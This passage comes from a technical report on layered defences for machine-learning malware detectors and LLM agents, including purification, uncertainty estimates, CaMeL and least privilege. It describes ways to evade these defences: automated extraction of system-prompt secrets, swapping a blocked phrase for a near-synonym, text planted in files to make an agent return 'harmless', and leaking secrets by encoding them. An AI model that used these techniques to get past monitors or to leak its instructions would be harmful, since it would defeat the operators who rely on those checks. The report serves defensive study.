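3. If the decision would have serious consequences, such as releasing a suspicious file or disconnecting a computer, run the analysis again with one part of the input changed.
4. Act if the score is clear and the test finds nothing wrong. Abstain if the models are unsure, and send the file to a sandbox. Escalate to a person if removing the planted text changes the verdict.

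Parts of this design already exist. CausalArmor and AgentSentry, for example, both test what caused an agent's action and then clean the text responsible.

Each step also changes what the next one measures. A generative purifier makes an unusual input more like the purifier's training data. Models that receive only the purified copy may then make confident predictions on an input that they would otherwise have scored as unfamiliar. The developer also has to calibrate the uncertainty scores on cleaned files, since the models will receive those in use.

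Scoring both versions avoids some of these problems. OWASP suggests running the model on the original input and on one or more distorted copies. If the results differ greatly, the system uses the result from the distorted copy and can raise an alert. Otherwise it uses the result from the original, which is usually more accurate.

### What three layers add up to

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

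0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But an attack that has passed one layer is no longer a typical attack. It may be unusually well disguised, or the layers may look at the same features. If an attack that passes the first layer has a 60% chance of passing the second, and one that passes both has an 80% chance of passing the third, the share is

0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.048, or 4.8%

That is 48 times as many successful attacks. The two extra layers have only halved the 10% that the first layer misses by itself.

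False alarms add up as well. If each of the three layers independently flags 2% of harmless files, and one alarm is enough to flag a file, the combined false-positive rate is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. A developer can lower this rate by requiring more than one alarm, but will then miss more malware. The table applies each rule to the earlier example of a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, again assuming independent layers.

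| Rule for flagging a file | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer on its own | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Any of the three layers | 999 | 58,749 | 1.7% |
| At least two layers | 972 | 1,183 | 45% |
| All three layers | 729 | 8 | 99% |

Requiring two alarms looks like the best compromise, but it depends heavily on the alarms being independent of each other. The sanitiser might flag a harmless packed program as malformed while the ensemble flags it as unfamiliar, so packing alone would set off both alarms. A single disguise might also get a malicious file past two layers. Instead of always requiring two alarms, a system can send files with one alarm to a sandbox and hold those with two for an analyst.

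Developers can measure this dependence by recording which attacks pass each layer, not just how many. In Li and colleagues' Android tests, DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN both missed every app altered by the stronger attack, so adding MultimodalNN as a second layer behind DeepDrebin would not have caught any of them. DeepDroid would have stopped most of them.

These calculations also assume that the attacks are fixed. An attacker who optimises against all three layers together can raise each layer's miss rate well above 10%, so combining miss rates from static tests does not give an upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

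### GuardAI: purification and uncertainty in one project

GuardAI is a three-year EU research project, due to end in September 2027, that aims to protect AI in drones, connected vehicles and 5G networks. The AI runs at the "edge", on small computers near the sensors instead of in a data centre. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools that includes input purifiers and uncertainty estimates, and a planned program that would choose defences to suit the threat. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) gives the first detailed results.

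One of the purifiers, VisionGuard, is a faster version of the diffusion purification described earlier, needing as few as 30 denoising steps instead of about 1,000. The table shows a classifier's accuracy with each purifier. The adaptive attack combines BPDA, which ignores the purifier when calculating the gradient, with averaging over the purifier's randomness.

| Images and attack | No defence | Standard diffusion purifier | VisionGuard |
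|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 93.8% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard gradient attack | 0% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Aerial photographs, no attack | 87.1% | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Aerial photographs, standard gradient attack | 0% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Faces, no attack | not given | 89.8% | 92.4% |
| Faces, adaptive attack | not given | 55.7% | 78.4% |

When nobody was attacking, purification lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on aerial photographs, which are closest to what a drone would see. It was also slow on larger images. On a small edge computer, VisionGuard took 0.2 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image but 7.6 seconds for a photograph of a face. A compressed version took 3.1 seconds.

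VisionGuard needs to be tested against an attack that uses the exact gradient before anyone can say that it is more robust than the standard purifier, because DiffPure did far better against BPDA than against an exact-gradient attack. The result for faces looks like a large improvement against an adaptive attacker, and Savva and colleagues present the compressed version's 74.3% as one. Pikoulis and colleagues, however, attribute the improvement to VisionGuard's predictable denoising steps, which they say mask the gradient and make BPDA ineffective.

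The project's uncertainty methods are more unusual. *Conflict-aware evidential deep learning*, or C-EDL, starts with a network that gives each possible label an amount of evidence instead of a probability. With *K* labels and evidence α₁ to α_K,

probability of label k = α_k ÷ S, and uncertainty = K ÷ S, where S is the total evidence

C-EDL makes several altered copies of the input that should keep the same label, and measures how much the evidence from these copies conflicts. The more conflict it finds, the more it shrinks all the evidence. Suppose the evidence for two labels is 16 and 4. The probabilities are 80% and 20%, and the uncertainty is the number of labels divided by the total evidence, 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. If conflict cuts the evidence to 4 and 1, the probabilities stay the same but the uncertainty rises to 0.4, which might be enough to send the input for review.

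C-EDL combines an uncertainty estimate with a simple counterfactual test, which checks whether changes that shouldn't matter affect the result. Pikoulis and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. At the highest attack strengths, the ordinary evidential network accepted more than 60% of images altered by a standard gradient attack, while C-EDL accepted less than 20%.

Another method, GUIDE, trains a small extra network to recognise when the main one is unreliable. Savva and colleagues report that it accepted at most 5% of attacked images and about 87% of ordinary ones. Rejecting 13% of ordinary inputs would be hard to sustain in security, because about 130,000 of every million ordinary files would need review.

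The published descriptions don't mention an attack designed to produce consistent evidence across C-EDL's altered copies of an input, or to make GUIDE's extra network confident. An attacker might approach C-EDL as Carlini and Wagner approached the dropout detector, when they searched for an image that every copy of a network would misclassify in the same way.

The GuardAI project hasn't yet shown whether purification and uncertainty estimates work better together, because by January 2026 it had tested them only separately. Pikoulis and colleagues list a unified pipeline and broader tests with adaptive attackers among the next steps. The results above also come from images, whereas the project's main security component, a 5G intrusion detector, uses more than 80 statistics about each network flow. A purifier that makes pictures look natural can't simply be applied to those statistics.

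### Do weak defences make a strong one?

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested whether combining defences made image classifiers harder to fool. They tried three combinations. Two had parts designed to complement each other, and the third combined three separate detectors. An attacker who knew about the defences could still fool each combination with small changes to the image, and the researchers concluded that an ensemble of weak defences isn't strong.

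Such an attacker can add the layers' scores into one quantity and search for an input that does well on the total, rather than beating the layers one at a time. Crawford and McClure did this with their planted text, which had to pass a detector and deceive an agent. Each new layer adds a term to the total, which may slow the search but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

The more recent *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study of nine defence configurations mentioned earlier, tested a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro whose instructions contained three secrets. An automated attacker, posing as a user, tried to extract them. Each round, it sent ten messages, kept the five that worked best, and used them and the chatbot's replies to write the next ten. It sent more than 20,000 messages in all.

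Each reply got a leak score from 0 to 1. Every secret in the reply added 0.30, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more consecutive words from its instructions added 0.05. The table shows the results of the long tests, which stopped after a reply scored at least 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round at which a reply scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching plus a language-model detector on the input | 39 |
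| Rules telling the model not to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| All of the above together | Never (highest score 0.10) |
| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | Never (highest score 0) |

The defence in the first row combines two detectors, and it failed soonest. The attacker found that one phrase triggered a block while a near-synonym didn't, and built the attack on the near-synonym. Short tests would have missed much of this. After 25 rounds, the defence with rules at the start and end had leaked in only 0.4% of cases, and its highest score was 0.05.

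The full stack did much better than any of its parts. Without the output filter, it leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no reply scored above 0.10. Since each secret is worth 0.30, no reply can have contained a complete secret. The study describes stacking as a way to limit the severity of leaks, which if anything understates this result. However, the result comes from a single campaign, and another might have caused a worse leak.

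Adding layers doesn't always help. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' second firewall, for example, only made the agent less useful.

### The case for layers

Each layer of defence can make an attack harder, even if no combination is unbreakable. A malware author who could once pad a file with harmless code might now also have to get an ensemble of models to agree that the file is safe, and keep that verdict from changing when an analyst's software removes suspicious text. Many attackers would choose an easier target. The extra work matters less if the attacker can automate the search for a file that passes, or reuse what the search finds.

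More layers also give defenders more chances to notice an attack in progress. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of prompting an investigation, an attacker who needs 50 attempts has only about an 8% chance of avoiding investigation (0.95⁵⁰). OWASP recommends looking for groups of very similar inputs from the same sender, and comparing each input with many earlier ones, because an attacker can hide a series of attempts among unrelated requests. Such monitoring doesn't work against an attacker who tests malware on a private copy of the product or spreads the attempts over many accounts.

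Layers of defence help most when they rely on different evidence, but a developer can lose that benefit by combining them badly. Savva and colleagues added an infrared camera to a drone's ordinary one. This raised a standard measure of detection accuracy from 39.9% to 53.3% in normal conditions, but only from 16.2% to 20.9% with random noise added. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that the infrared result replaced the ordinary one only where the two detections overlapped by more than half, which made the infrared camera partly dependent on the ordinary one.

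None of the three defences reliably catches false information, such as a well-known company's name in a malicious file. It would be more useful to add evidence that the malware author can't easily fake, such as a digital signature or what the program does in a sandbox. A fourth layer that reads the same file in the same way wouldn't solve the problem.

### Limits that don't depend on a model's judgement

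All these layers either use a model to judge untrusted material or depend on a model's output. A developer can also limit the harm a wrong judgement can do, usually by following the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs.

OWASP describes three versions of this for agents. The simplest gives an agent the same permissions as the person it works for, which are often far broader than its task requires. A stricter version bases permissions on the task, so an agent that summarises email can read messages but not send them. The strictest gives each agent only what it needs at that moment, and can withdraw permissions as soon as untrusted data arrives. But developers don't always know in advance what a task will need, and tend to allow too much.

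Such limits suit security agents because their tasks are often narrow. An agent that sorts suspicious files only has to read them and submit a verdict, so it doesn't need passwords, internet access or permission to delete anything. With these limits, the worst result if malware takes over the agent is a wrong verdict, though that can still be serious if other software acts on it automatically.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, goes further by separating control from data. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. An injected instruction can't add a step, because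 the model that wrote the program never received it.

CaMeL is the closest that agents have come to the parameterised query, which fixed SQL injection. But untrusted material still supplies the values that the program uses. If the program's plan is to analyse a file and submit the verdict, text planted in the file can't make the agent send an email, but it may still cause the model reading the file to return "harmless". CaMeL is also better suited to work that can be planned in advance than to an investigation in which each discovery determines the next step.

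### Checking the output in ordinary code

The output filter in the April 2026 study is a much simpler control. It searches each reply for text from the chatbot's instructions and blocks the reply if it finds any.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that had the filter. That figure may be for each configuration, because each ran three times with 5,000 attacks per run, which would make 30,000 in total. If each of the six runs counts as one campaign, zero successes give an upper limit of 46% on the chance that another campaign by this attacker would succeed.

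A more serious weakness is that the filter and the leak score both searched for exact text from the instructions, so the filter would have blocked almost any reply that the score could count as a leak. Neither would have detected a secret that the model encoded, reworded or spelled out one letter at a time, as the study acknowledges. The study also reports that attacks on other defences extracted information from changes in when the model refused, without the secret ever appearing in a reply. The zero therefore shows that the filter stops exact copies, which is useful, but not that the secrets were safe. The study doesn't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

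Even a perfect result wouldn't carry over to malware detection, because the filter's task is much easier. The developer can give the filter an exact list of the three secrets. A long random password almost never appears in a reply by chance, so a match is nearly always a real leak. Nobody has a complete list of malicious programs, and for a file that no one has seen before, there is no known answer to check the component's verdict against. Ordinary code can check that the verdict is one of the permitted choices, but not that it is correct.

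Code can still enforce rules around the verdict. For example, it can refuse to release any file that lacks a valid signature, or limit how many computers an agent may disconnect in an hour. The study also recommends keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, which works better than any filter because the model can't reveal information it was never given.

### What official guidance recommends

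OWASP includes all three defences in some form, each with a warning. It calls input distortion effective against evasion and poisoning, but warns that attackers can find ways around it and that black-box attacks don't use the gradients it disrupts. It lists uncertainty estimates as one way to detect altered inputs, but warns that attackers may design inputs to fool both the model and the detector. It is more sceptical of checks for unusual inputs, which it says are often ineffective against evasion because attackers make their inputs look normal. Its advice to compare results on original and distorted inputs is the closest it comes to counterfactual testing.

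The guidance is also uneven. OWASP mentions gradient masking as one way to make a model more robust, although the same page cites *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. OWASP also says that ISO/IEC standards don't yet cover distorting inputs, detecting adversarial inputs or filtering sensitive output, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends modifying inputs and detecting adversarial examples.

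Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST is more selective, listing three kinds of defence against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (proving mathematically how a model will behave). Smoothing is related to sanitising because it adds noise to the input, but purification and uncertainty estimates aren't on the list. For prompt injection, the taxonomy advises designers to assume that attacks may succeed, and suggests measures such as using several models with different permissions.

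The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same position on prompt injection, as described earlier. OWASP also considers filtering worthwhile only up to a point, and recommends tests tailored to the system to find out what an attack could still do. It then relies on human approval for a few critical actions, automatic checks for suspicious behaviour, and limited permissions. It considers limited permissions far more effective than automatic checks, because a check can act only after the agent has started to misbehave.
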